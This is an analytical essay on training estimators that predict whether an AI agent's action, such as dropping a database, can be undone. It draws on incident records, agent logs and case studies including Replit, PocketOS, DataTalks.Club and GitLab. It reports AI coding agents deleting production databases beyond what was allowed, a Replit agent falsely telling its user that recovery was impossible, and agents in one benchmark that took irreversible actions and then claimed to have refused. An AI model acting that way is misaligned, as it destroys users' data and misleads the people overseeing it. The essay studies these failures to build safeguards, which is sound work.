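# Learning irreversibility from incident records and operational logs

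## What counts as irreversible, and what an estimator must predict

An irreversibility estimator is a model that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns the probability that the action's effect will be impossible to undo. Suppose a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools, is about to delete a table from a company's database. The agent can't safely test whether the deletion is reversible by trying it, but it could learn from records of the many deletions that people and programs have already made. Some of those deletions went badly and someone wrote about them, while others left only a line in a server log. How much the agent could learn from these records depends on what the estimator must predict, and the word "irreversible" is too vague to settle that.

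### The degree of reversibility

The cleanest definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action as

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; p_{\pi}\big(s \in \tau_{t+1:\infty} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big)$$

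Here $s$ is the state before the action (the database with the table in it), and $a$ is the action at time $t$. The policy $\pi$ is a rule for what to do in every state from then on. The sequence of states that follows is $\tau_{t+1:\infty}$, so $s \in \tau_{t+1:\infty}$ means that the old state occurs again later. $p_\pi$ is the probability of that event when the agent follows $\pi$, and the supremum, $\sup$, is the highest value that any policy can reach or approach.

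An action with $\varphi = 1$ is reversible and one with $\varphi = 0$ is irreversible. In a deterministic world, $\varphi$ is always 0 or 1, because either some sequence of actions leads back or none does. When chance is involved, $\varphi$ can fall in between, as when a restore job works nine times in ten. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define $\varphi_K$, which counts only returns within $K$ steps, and $\varphi_\pi$, which applies to one fixed policy. They then estimate reversibility from the order in which states follow one another.

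The difference between $\varphi$ and $\varphi_\pi$ matters when working from records. If a usable copy of the table is on another disk, some policy can reload it, so $\varphi$ is close to 1 even if this particular agent would never find the copy. A record shows what one team achieved in one incident, which is evidence about $\varphi_\pi$ for that team's $\pi$. A failed recovery is therefore weaker evidence of irreversibility than it looks, because a better policy might have succeeded.

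### Who can restore, with what, and by when

The formula has a single actor, but real deletions involve several, with different means of recovering the data. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that one call to the cloud host Railway removed the storage volume and the backups on it. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The deletion was irreversible for PocketOS at that point, but not for Railway, which restored the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

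The call was `volumeDelete`, which Abdelwahab reproduces in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the same call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions through the dashboard. "Permanently" apparently meant that customers could not undo the deletion themselves.

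One later customer hoped for the same rescue. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, described the loss of a schema, a named group of tables, that held bookings, customer data and financial records. The reply that the forum marks as the solution distinguished two layers. The PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, an event in the host's infrastructure, and the host keeps a snapshot against such events. The `DROP` command was a valid query inside a database that was running normally, and Railway cannot roll back single queries unless the customer has made backups. So deleting the whole disk turned out to be easier to undo than one line of SQL. (The forum lists the thread as solved, although the customer was still trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log of changes.)

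Backups also expire. Railway's *Backups* lists retention periods of 6 days for daily backups, 27 for weekly and 89 for monthly. If a customer schedules only daily backups and nobody notices a mistaken deletion for a week, every backup containing the deleted data will have expired. A snapshot restores only what existed when it was taken. Railway offers point-in-time recovery for rows written later, but the customer must have turned on an archive of changes before the accident.

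*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration that cover most of this. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, the acting party must already be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second condition because only the host could reach the surviving copy. A leaked document fails the third, so a backup cannot reverse the leak.

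Their small experiments with SQLite, a widely used database program, also count against reading "return to $s$" too literally. When an agent created a table with an auto-incrementing key and then dropped it, SQLite left behind an empty bookkeeping table, so the database did not quite return to its earlier state. When another user had added a row to a newly created table, dropping the table restored the earlier state exactly but destroyed that user's row. Under the formula, the first undo fails and the second succeeds, but most people would judge them the other way round.

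A workable definition of an irreversible outcome has to name the parties. It is a change that those parties cannot undo with the means and time available to them. The PocketOS deletion qualifies if PocketOS is the only party counted, but if Railway is included, it is a recovered failure, meaning that damage occurred and somebody later undid it.

### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Reversibility and harm vary independently, and all four combinations occur.

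| | Harmless or wanted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to a private file that has a saved copy | A serious outage that engineers repair completely |
| Irreversible | An email that a customer wanted to receive | Deletion of unique records that have no backup |

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that no planner, however good, can unsend an email after delivery, yet nearly all such messages do no damage. They nonetheless class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible. Under the definition above, a sent email is irreversible, because a correction does not undo the reading. Irreversibility can even be welcome, because some irreversible steps, as Grinsztajn and colleagues note, remove a risk for good.

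The upper right cell needs some care too. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers did not get back the hours they had spent on emergency manual work. Whether an outage counts as fully repaired depends on which change is being tracked, so the person who labels the record has to choose that change beforehand. People write up incidents that cause harm, so an estimator fitted to their accounts may learn to distinguish the columns of this table when it is meant to distinguish the rows.

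### What goes in, what comes out, and what it is for

A command's name shows very little about whether its effects can be reversed, so the estimator's input has to include the situation. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's restore function. This recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari, and it did not recover unsaved text from a rich-text editor in any of the three. For the database table, the relevant input would be which database this is, what copies exist and how old they are, who may restore them, and who else has written to or read from the table since. The estimator outputs a probability, relative to stated parties and a stated deadline.

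Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a working example of this use in *POLAR*, but without learning. Given a proposed tool call and the current state of a customer-service database, their program searches hand-written rules for a sequence of calls that would reverse the effect. It scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, so one irreversible step makes the whole score zero. A separate policy uses the score to approve the call, veto it or request confirmation. The policy behind their main results vetoed any call that scored below 0.80 or had no complete reversing sequence. The scores are based on the rule-writers' judgment about each tool, which a learned estimator would replace with observed frequencies.

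A gate of this kind can lower task scores. Across six agent models and three simulated domains, Kang and colleagues found that the veto improved the average task score in only eight of eighteen combinations, and for one model on retail tasks the score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. They acknowledge that task score does not measure prevented harm, so these figures cannot show whether the harm prevented justified the lower scores.

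The threshold for asking a person before acting depends on how often actions are mistakes and how bad an unrecoverable mistake is compared with the interruption. Suppose that 1% of deletions are mistakes, that an unrecoverable mistake is 10,000 times as bad as taking a minute of somebody's attention, and that the person asked needs a minute and reliably catches mistakes. Asking is then worthwhile when the probability of irreversibility exceeds 1%. An estimator that cannot distinguish 0.5% from 5% is of little help here, even if it ranks obvious cases correctly.

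The estimator must also produce its estimate before the agent acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 language models, documents agents that committed an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action in a long task limits which corrections are possible later, so the damage includes everything that follows from that action.

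### Why the agent cannot learn this by trying

To learn what deleting database tables does, an agent using ordinary machine learning would delete some and observe the results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, trying everything is a sound strategy because later good performance makes up for early losses.

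In their counterexample, "Heaven or Hell", an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No agent, however clever, can choose safely, because any action it tries might be the bad one and any action it neglects might be the good one.

Theorists have often avoided the problem by periodically resetting the agent to its starting point, or by assuming that every state remains reachable from every other. A subtler way to avoid it is to judge the agent only on the states it reaches. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret, the difference between the agent's total reward and that of a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches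 Heaven accumulates regret at every later step.

What gets the agent out of the dilemma is the mentor. At any step the agent may ask, and the mentor demonstrates what he or she would do in that state. The agent thus acquires a competent action without having tried the alternatives. It can reuse the answer in similar states, on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

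Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, the paper's term for an irreparable error, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The inequality means that if the agent in state $s$ takes the action that the mentor chose in state $s'$, that probability changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the states. In the resulting algorithm, a default learner proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is close enough, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it asks. An agent that has seen a senior engineer drop tables only in a test database should ask before dropping them in a production database.

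Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance and asks less and less often. The guarantee is weak in practice. Both bounds grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound for ten dimensions and a million steps is about 530,000 questions. The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly. According to its own later account, the PocketOS agent had guessed that its deletion would affect only a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. A distance measure that treated staging and production as close together would have allowed the deletion.

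Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of offline data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also mention learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as when someone who survives serious food poisoning is more careful afterwards, though their model leaves this out. Records of past work could in principle provide both the initial data and examples of such experiences.

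### The kinds of record

A postmortem is an account of a failure that the people responsible for the system write afterwards. It usually includes a timeline, a diagnosis and a list of repairs. An incident database collects many such failures, often from outside accounts, and describes them using the same fields so that readers can search and count them. The term incident record covers both postmortems and database entries.

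Software or instruments write an operational log automatically, in chronological order, as states change and actions occur. The log covers ordinary work as well as failures, so a deletion that ruined a company appears alongside thousands of routine ones. A near-miss report describes an event that could have ended in irreversible loss but did not, either because someone stopped it or repaired the damage, or by luck.

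None of these can replace the mentor. Irreversible outcomes are rare, so even a large collection may contain few positive examples, meaning recorded cases in which the loss was final. The collection is also subject to selection bias, because whether anyone records an event depends on what kind of event it was and who survived to describe it. Finally, the mentor supplies a good action for the current state, while a record of a deleted table covers only the deletion and its aftermath, not what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

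## What the records contain and how to label them

To fit an estimator, somebody has to turn every record into a row with the same fields. For irreversibility, the row needs at least these:

- The situation, $s$: what existed before the action, for instance which database it was and who was using it.
- The action, $a$: the exact command with its arguments.
- The recovery means, $m$: the copies, tools and permissions that the stated parties had.
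- The recovery attempts, $r$: who tried what, and when.
- The outcome, $(t, \delta)$: if the parties restored the earlier state, $\delta = 1$ and $t$ is the time they took. If they had not done so when the record ends, $\delta = 0$ and $t$ is the time from the action to the end of the record.

Only $s$, $a$ and $m$ can serve as inputs, because the agent needs its estimate before it acts. The attempts come after the action, so they help only to check the outcome.

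The recovery means are hard to label because people often learn whether their backups work only when they need them. In January 2017 the staff of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, believed that they had daily database backups, but the storage bucket was empty. Entering "daily backups" for $m$ would be false, and "no working backup" would be true but unknown to anyone at GitLab at the time. The most useful entry is probably what an inspection just before the action would have shown, because an agent can check a bucket before it acts.

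### Which record holds which field

| | Situation | Action | Recovery means | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases (AIID, AIAAIC) | In outline | In ordinary words | Rarely | Sometimes, in linked news reports | As known to journalists at the time |
| Software postmortems | In detail | Often the exact command | Usually, especially those that failed | Usually, with times | As known at publication |
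| Agent logs | Whatever the agent had looked up | Exact call and arguments | Only if the agent checked | Only within the same run | Rarely, because the log stops with the run |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) collect publicly reported cases in which AI systems did harm or caused controversy. Each entry is a summary with links to news reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to code such entries in detail and found that the reports rarely described approval requirements, background execution or the scope of the agent's actions consistently enough to do so. An irreversibility estimator would need these details.

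Postmortems describe recovery much better, because their writers had access to the systems and had to explain why repair took so long. Agent logs are more useful for exact actions, which are easy to get in bulk, at least from benchmarks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs, with 12,076 tool calls, through their own action classifier. But nobody in those runs went back later to restore anything, so Waghmare and Sufi had to simulate saved copies to see what difference they would have made. Only 15 of the 59 file additions in the logs met their conditions for the simulation.

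### How much filtering comes first

Wang and colleagues looked for failures in the interaction between people and deployed AI agents. On 17 June 2026 they took all 2,249 records from AIAAIC and all 1,505 from AIID, 3,754 in total. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, of which 29 were duplicates. They checked the remaining 950 against the linked news reports and excluded 135 because the subject was not a deployed agent, 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure, and 68 because the failure did not arise in the interaction. That left 695 incidents, or 18.5% of the original records.

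The search also missed some relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues sampled 280 of the 2,775 records it had not retrieved and found that 23 belonged in the corpus. If that rate holds for all the unretrieved records, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, about a quarter of all those in the two databases. Neither database includes all the incidents in the other. Among 20 AIAAIC and 16 AIID entries with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

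For irreversibility the filtering would have to go further. Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved agents with low autonomy, such as a chatbot that made up newspaper articles, and many of those changed nothing that anyone could restore. The nearest thing to an irreversibility label in the corpus is a failure type called "no effective repair", which applies when the people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy. One example is a coding agent that deleted a whole drive partition, after which recovery largely failed. Another is a defamatory answer from Microsoft Copilot that came back three days after its removal. The second is a repeated failure to fix a product, and an estimator that learned from both as positive examples would learn something other than irreversibility. (The compilers of a smaller collection, the Agent Incident Registry, found too little source coverage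 to analyse reversibility at all.)

So these database entries are better used to find first-hand accounts. Three deletions show how much the label can change when someone reads those accounts.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit users describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the production database. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The app used the same database for development and live data.

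The agent then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. LatestLY reproduces two posts by Lemkin dated 18 July, one about the deletion and one in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

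Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Fast Company, in a passage that appears in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also credits Replit. These accounts may describe the same event, since the user starts a rollback and the company's system carries it out. But if only a restoration by Lemkin counts, the label depends on which account is right.

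The database entries are less accurate. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It carries the date 19 July, a day after Lemkin's post about the rollback, and it describes the loss as "permanent". The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* ends with "Leading to Loss of Production Data". Its description has the agent's false claim "delaying recovery", which implies that a recovery took place, and in the next sentence reports significant data loss. Somebody who labels from titles would record a positive example here. The correct label is a recovered failure, with a recovery time of about a day or less. (The case is well known enough that the makers of ROGUE-AI have rebuilt it.)

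Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim about whether the data could be recovered, which was wrong. Anyone who labels agent logs should also challenge such claims, because a logged tool call is an observation, but an agent's statement about whether data can be recovered is only a prediction.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free-standing courses through its own platform. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives an almost hourly account of what happened.

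Both sites shared one set-up in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform uses a state file to track what exists, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to create duplicates of the existing infrastructure when he ran it on his new computer. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked the folder, replaced the current state file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`. This command would have removed the duplicates if the newer state file had still been in place, but with the older one it removed the production database, the network and the servers. The command is identical in both cases, so a row that leaves out the state file omits what determined which resources were deleted.

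The deletion happened at about 11 p.m. on 26 February. Grigorev looked for the nightly snapshots and found none. The AWS event log listed a backup from 2 a.m., but nothing opened when he clicked on it, because the snapshots had been deleted with the database. Even a machine-made log line about a backup proves only that the backup once existed. Around midnight he upgraded to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. By about 12:30 a.m. AWS staff had found a snapshot on their side that he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the recovered table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

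Eight days after that, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) still reported that Grigorev had lost 2.5 years of data. AIID's title for the incident mentions the deletion of the infrastructure, database and snapshots but not their restoration. The headline of one news report filed under it, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), also omits the restoration. Fortune (2026) mentioned it in half a sentence.

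Here the label depends on the time and on the parties even if every account is accurate:

| Case and time of the evidence | Who may restore | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 18 July, going by the agent's claim | Lemkin | Irreversible |
| Replit, later posts of 18 July | Lemkin and Replit | Recovered failure |
| DataTalks.Club, 26 February, before midnight | Grigorev | No recovery means found |
| DataTalks.Club, 27 February, 12:30 a.m. | Grigorev and AWS | Not recovered yet |
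| DataTalks.Club, 27 February, late evening | Grigorev and AWS | Recovered failure |
| DataTalks.Club, any later date | Grigorev without AWS | Irreversible, at least for older courses |

The last row needs its qualification because Grigorev was already planning how to rebuild the data for the course then in progress. He wrote that the loss would have been permanent for the older courses. The label also depends on the deadline. If the platform had needed its data back within twelve hours, the outcome would count as irreversible for Grigorev and AWS together.

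### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually full account of an accident that involved no AI agent. An engineer was trying to repair the link between the main database server and its standby. At about 23:30 UTC, the engineer ran a command to empty the database directory on the main server, mistaking it for the standby. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

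GitLab nominally had several ways to recover the data. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, but the mail server rejected its error emails. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the staff assumed that the other procedures were enough. Engineers had just wiped the standby as part of the repair, so they couldn't recover the data from it either. Most of the data was saved by a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand at about 17:20 for an unrelated test. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours.

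This outcome needs more than one label. GitLab recovered all the data from before 17:20 but permanently lost about 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts from the next six hours. Git repositories, which hold the projects' code, were on other servers and were not damaged. Staff could partly recover the roughly 5,000 new projects by recreating them from those repositories in their most basic form, without issues or merge requests.

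Reports of what was lost changed over ten days. In its notice of 1 February, GitLab (2017) listed projects among the data that would be lost. The Register's *GitLab.com successfully restores data from a staging server* (2017) shows that by the next day the company thought it could recreate projects whose owners' accounts had existed before the loss. Yet BYU's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, an entry in a database of software postmortems, lists all 5,000 projects under permanent data loss. It repeats the total from GitLab's own postmortem, which mentions the partial rebuilding only in its answers to users' questions near the end.

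A labeller should therefore split such a case into one row for each kind of data. Of the three cases, only GitLab's yields a clear positive example when everyone who tried to help is included. It is also the only one whose account gives the reasons, procedure by procedure, that no better copy existed. It seems sensible to require this for a positive label. The account should list the places where a copy could have been and give the reason each one failed. The word "permanent" in a headline is not evidence, and neither is a victim's failure to find a backup on the first evening.

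### "Not recovered yet" is a censored outcome

Many records will not meet that condition. They end while someone is still looking for a copy, or when the journalist stops following the story. Labeling all of them irreversible inflates the share of positive examples. Leaving them out also biases the estimate, because it removes slow recoveries along with real losses.

Statisticians treat such outcomes as censored, because the record shows that recovery had not happened by $t$, but not when or whether it happened later. Ordinary survival analysis, the study of how long events take to happen, often assumes that the event eventually happens. A mixture cure model allows for cases where it never does. The name comes from medicine, where the event is relapse and cured patients never have one. Here the event is restoration, so the "cured" group consists of the losses that are never restored.

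Let $T$ be the time from the action to restoration, and let $S(t)$ be the probability that the parties have not restored the earlier state by time $t$. Then

$$S(t) = p + (1-p)\,S_0(t)$$

where $p$ is the share never recovered and $S_0(t)$ is the probability that a recoverable case is still waiting at time $t$. As $t$ grows, $S_0(t)$ falls to zero and the curve flattens out at $p$.

Suppose that $p$ is 10% and that half of the remaining recoverable cases come back each day, so that $S_0(t) = 2^{-t}$ with $t$ in days.

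| Days since the action | Not restored, $S(t)$ | Share of these that nobody will ever restore, $p/S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 18% |
| 3 | 21% | 47% |
| 7 | 10.7% | 93% |
| 30 | 10.0% | Almost 100% |

Labeling every case by its state after one day makes 55% look irreversible, when only 10% are. Labeling cases by their state after a week gives a nearly correct figure.

To fit the model, each case contributes one factor to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given the parameters. A case restored at time $t_i$ contributes $(1-p)f_0(t_i)$, where $f_0$ is the density that corresponds to $S_0$, and a case still open at time $c_j$ contributes the whole of $S(c_j)$:

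$$L = \prod_{i\ \text{restored}} (1-p)\,f_0(t_i)\ \prod_{j\ \text{open}} \big[\,p + (1-p)\,S_0(c_j)\,\big]$$

An open case therefore counts partly as a loss and partly as a slow recovery, and the proportions depend on how long it has been open. An estimator can model $p$ as a function of the situation, the action and the means of recovery, for example with logistic regression. Because this $p$ describes what the people in the records achieved, it is an upper estimate of irreversibility in the sense of $\varphi$.

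The records have to be long enough to reach the flat part of the curve, because that part gives $p$. In the example, a tenth of the losses are final. In a second, hypothetical case, every loss is recoverable ($p = 0$) and half of the open cases come back every 1.16 days. After half a day, 73.6% of cases are open in the example and 74.2% in the second case, and after a full day 55% are open in both. With a thousand incidents, the sampling error at half a day is about 1.4 percentage points, so one day of follow-up could not distinguish the two. After a week, 10.7% are open in the example and 1.5% in the second case, and the difference is obvious.

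How long to follow a case before labeling a deletion irreversible depends on where copies might still exist. Railway keeps monthly backups for 89 days, so a victim who thought the data was lost could in principle get it back almost three months later, when somebody finds the right copy. After the last copy expires, recovery from backup is no longer possible. News reports seldom follow a case for that long, so anyone who wants good labels would have to go back to the victims and ask whether they recovered their data.

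The model also assumes that cases drop out of view for reasons unrelated to their chance of recovery, which is doubtful. People sometimes give up because they have learned that no copy exists, and sometimes decide against a restoration that would work. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* describes a test of the disaster recovery process that ran against the live service by mistake. The team was at first unsure whether its latest backup predated the accident. By the time they knew that it did, they judged that users had begun to restore their own projects and that another full restoration would be needlessly disruptive. A row for this case with $\delta = 0$ would look like a failed recovery, although the team had the backup and chose not to do a full restoration from it.

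The two OECD entries are a separate problem because their labels are wrong. Both are dated after the restorations, so the outcome was already available. A cure model doesn't correct wrong labels. Someone has to check the first-hand accounts, or at least check a sample to estimate how often the databases record the wrong outcome.

### Declaring the label instead

Someone who knows a tool can also label its effects as reversible or irreversible in advance, without waiting for an accident. Waghmare and Sufi did this for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their Reversibility Classes have five levels, and a class applies to a call that works as requested, for a stated acting party in a stated environment.

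| Class | Criterion | Tools in the registry | Registry's labels in the review sample | Labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the declared boundary | 333 | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can write the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 | 18 | 26 |
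| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 | 34 | 65 |

The classes solve some problems with incident records. They cover tools that have never failed in public, and they include harmless actions as well as harmful ones. They also make explicit who is needed to undo an action. Grigorev's deletion would be R3 because he needed AWS's help.

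To check the registry's labels, Waghmare and Sufi drew 150 tools for review. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the registry's authors. He also rated 139 of the tools by approving an AI system's proposed ratings in batches, and some of those proposals contained mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat the 51% match as an accuracy figure, rightly in light of these limits.

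The sample included all 31 tools that the registry had classed as restorable, but after review the class contained only two. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who may have seen the change, who can perform the recovery, and whether possible failures count. Accounts of the Replit and DataTalks.Club incidents differed on much the same questions, so declaring a tool's class in advance does not avoid them.

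Developers' own declarations are no substitute. Tools in the protocol can carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the registry. Nobody knows which label was correct in each case, but the hints cannot express compensation, so none of them could produce an R2.

### Later edits change what can be restored

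Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the declared recoveries by carrying them out. These tests are the most useful part of their work for anyone labeling outcomes, although they are small and use deliberately chosen cases.

In the file tests, an agent edited a private file after the test program had saved a copy. When nobody touched the file afterwards, restoring the copy undid the edit exactly. When another person had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

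In Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, a commit is a saved step in a project's history. The registry classed making a commit as restorable because a command can undo the latest one. But if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. And if the agent had made its commit in the middle of a merge, the command did not restore the markers of the unfinished merge.

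With SQLite, the test program saved the old values before the agent changed a row, then ran a reverse update that applied only if the row still had the agent's value. This worked even when someone had since changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the reverse update did nothing and left the newer value in place. The registry classes this tool as R4 because an ordinary rollback can't undo a change once it is committed, but a copy of the old values was enough to make most of these changes reversible.

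The Cambridge team found that changes become harder to reverse over time as other people build on them. The outcome field should therefore record both whether the old state was restored and whether legitimate later work survived. GitLab's engineers deliberately made the restored database differ from the old one, raising all its counters by 100,000 so that new items would not reuse numbers from the lost six hours.

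### Declaring the way back

The rules in POLAR, the program that Kang and colleagues built to score the reversibility of an agent's tool calls, are declarations of a different kind. A Reversibility Class gives the result for a tool, with extra rules for particular arguments. Kang and colleagues instead wrote down which tool reverses which, using relations in five tiers:

| Relation | Score for the step |
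|---|---|
| One tool is the exact inverse of another | $w$ |
| The effect is reversible within a stated bound | $w$ if the bound holds now, otherwise 0 |
| One tool compensates for another, with some loss | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The tool irreversibly uses something up | 0 |
| The tool has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here $w$ is the rule-writer's confidence in the relation and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss, for example a cancellation fee. The bound in the second row makes the method sensitive to the situation, because the program checks it against the current state of the database.

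Kang and colleagues found only four scores among the 979 plans that passed the threshold: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Each score reflects a kind of rule and the weights that its writer chose, so it isn't a measured probability. No one has observed that steps with a score of 0.81 succeed 81% of the time, and the program does not run the reversing sequence to see whether it works.

The veto raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, three on telecom and one on retail. In retail the program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which many customers want, because the rules class them as having outside effects.

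Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues ran a version of the program that allowed only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every call that would change anything. It raised the score by 0.087, while the full set of relations raised it by 0.080 in a comparable run. These gains are not distinguishable, because the intervals overlap and each version had its own baseline. On this evidence, a weak agent on airline tasks benefits from making fewer changes, and hand-written inverses have not yet added to that benefit.

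Both systems also rely on declarations of how recovery ought to work, and incident records show that these can be wrong. GitLab's daily backups and Grigorev's nightly snapshots would have justified a much more optimistic class than the facts did. Declarations can also be too pessimistic, as when AWS had a copy that its customer could not see. Declared classes are probably best used as a starting estimate, or as one more input, and then corrected using observed recoveries.

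Backup tests can provide such observations without an accident. After his accident, Grigorev set up a job that、every morning at about 3 a.m., builds a new database from the previous night's backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. GitLab included automated backup tests in its list of repairs. Each test adds a row with a known situation, means of recovery and result, without any loss.

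## Learning from the order of events in ordinary logs

Tool reviews, backup tests and calls to the victims of a deletion all take somebody's time for every label. Logs of ordinary work already have timestamps, and under some conditions the order of events can stand in for the label. If thousands of logs show a database table present and later absent, and none shows the reverse order, then dropping the table may be irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with two falling objects. A glass that falls and shatters is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards, but a rubber ball bounces back up, so in a random pair of observations the table comes first only half the time.

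### How time order becomes a training signal

Grinsztajn and colleagues, who defined the degree of reversibility $\varphi$, estimate it through a quantity they call precedence. Take two states $s$ and $s'$ that both occur in a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states from one run. Their precedence under the policy $\pi$ that produced the runs is

$$\psi_\pi(s,s') = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\#(s \to s')]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\#(s \to s')] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\#(s' \to s)]}$$

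where $\#(s \to s')$ counts the pairs of moments in a run at which $s$ comes before $s'$, and the ratio is taken in the limit of long runs. A value near 1 means that $s'$ almost always comes later. An action's score, its empirical reversibility, puts the two states the other way round:

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of states that follow the action. The score is the share of pairs in which the old state comes after the new one.

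The order of the arguments is easy to get wrong. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) defines $\psi(s,s')$ as the probability that $s$ comes after $s'$ but leaves the second formula unchanged, which turns a score for reversibility into a score for irreversibility. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because its experiments count returns directly and never use that formula.

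In practice states are too numerous to count, and a neural network learns the order instead:

1. Sample two observations from the same trajectory, at most $w$ steps apart. Events far apart in time tend to be either trivial or impossible to order.
2. Shuffle the two, and keep the true order as the answer.
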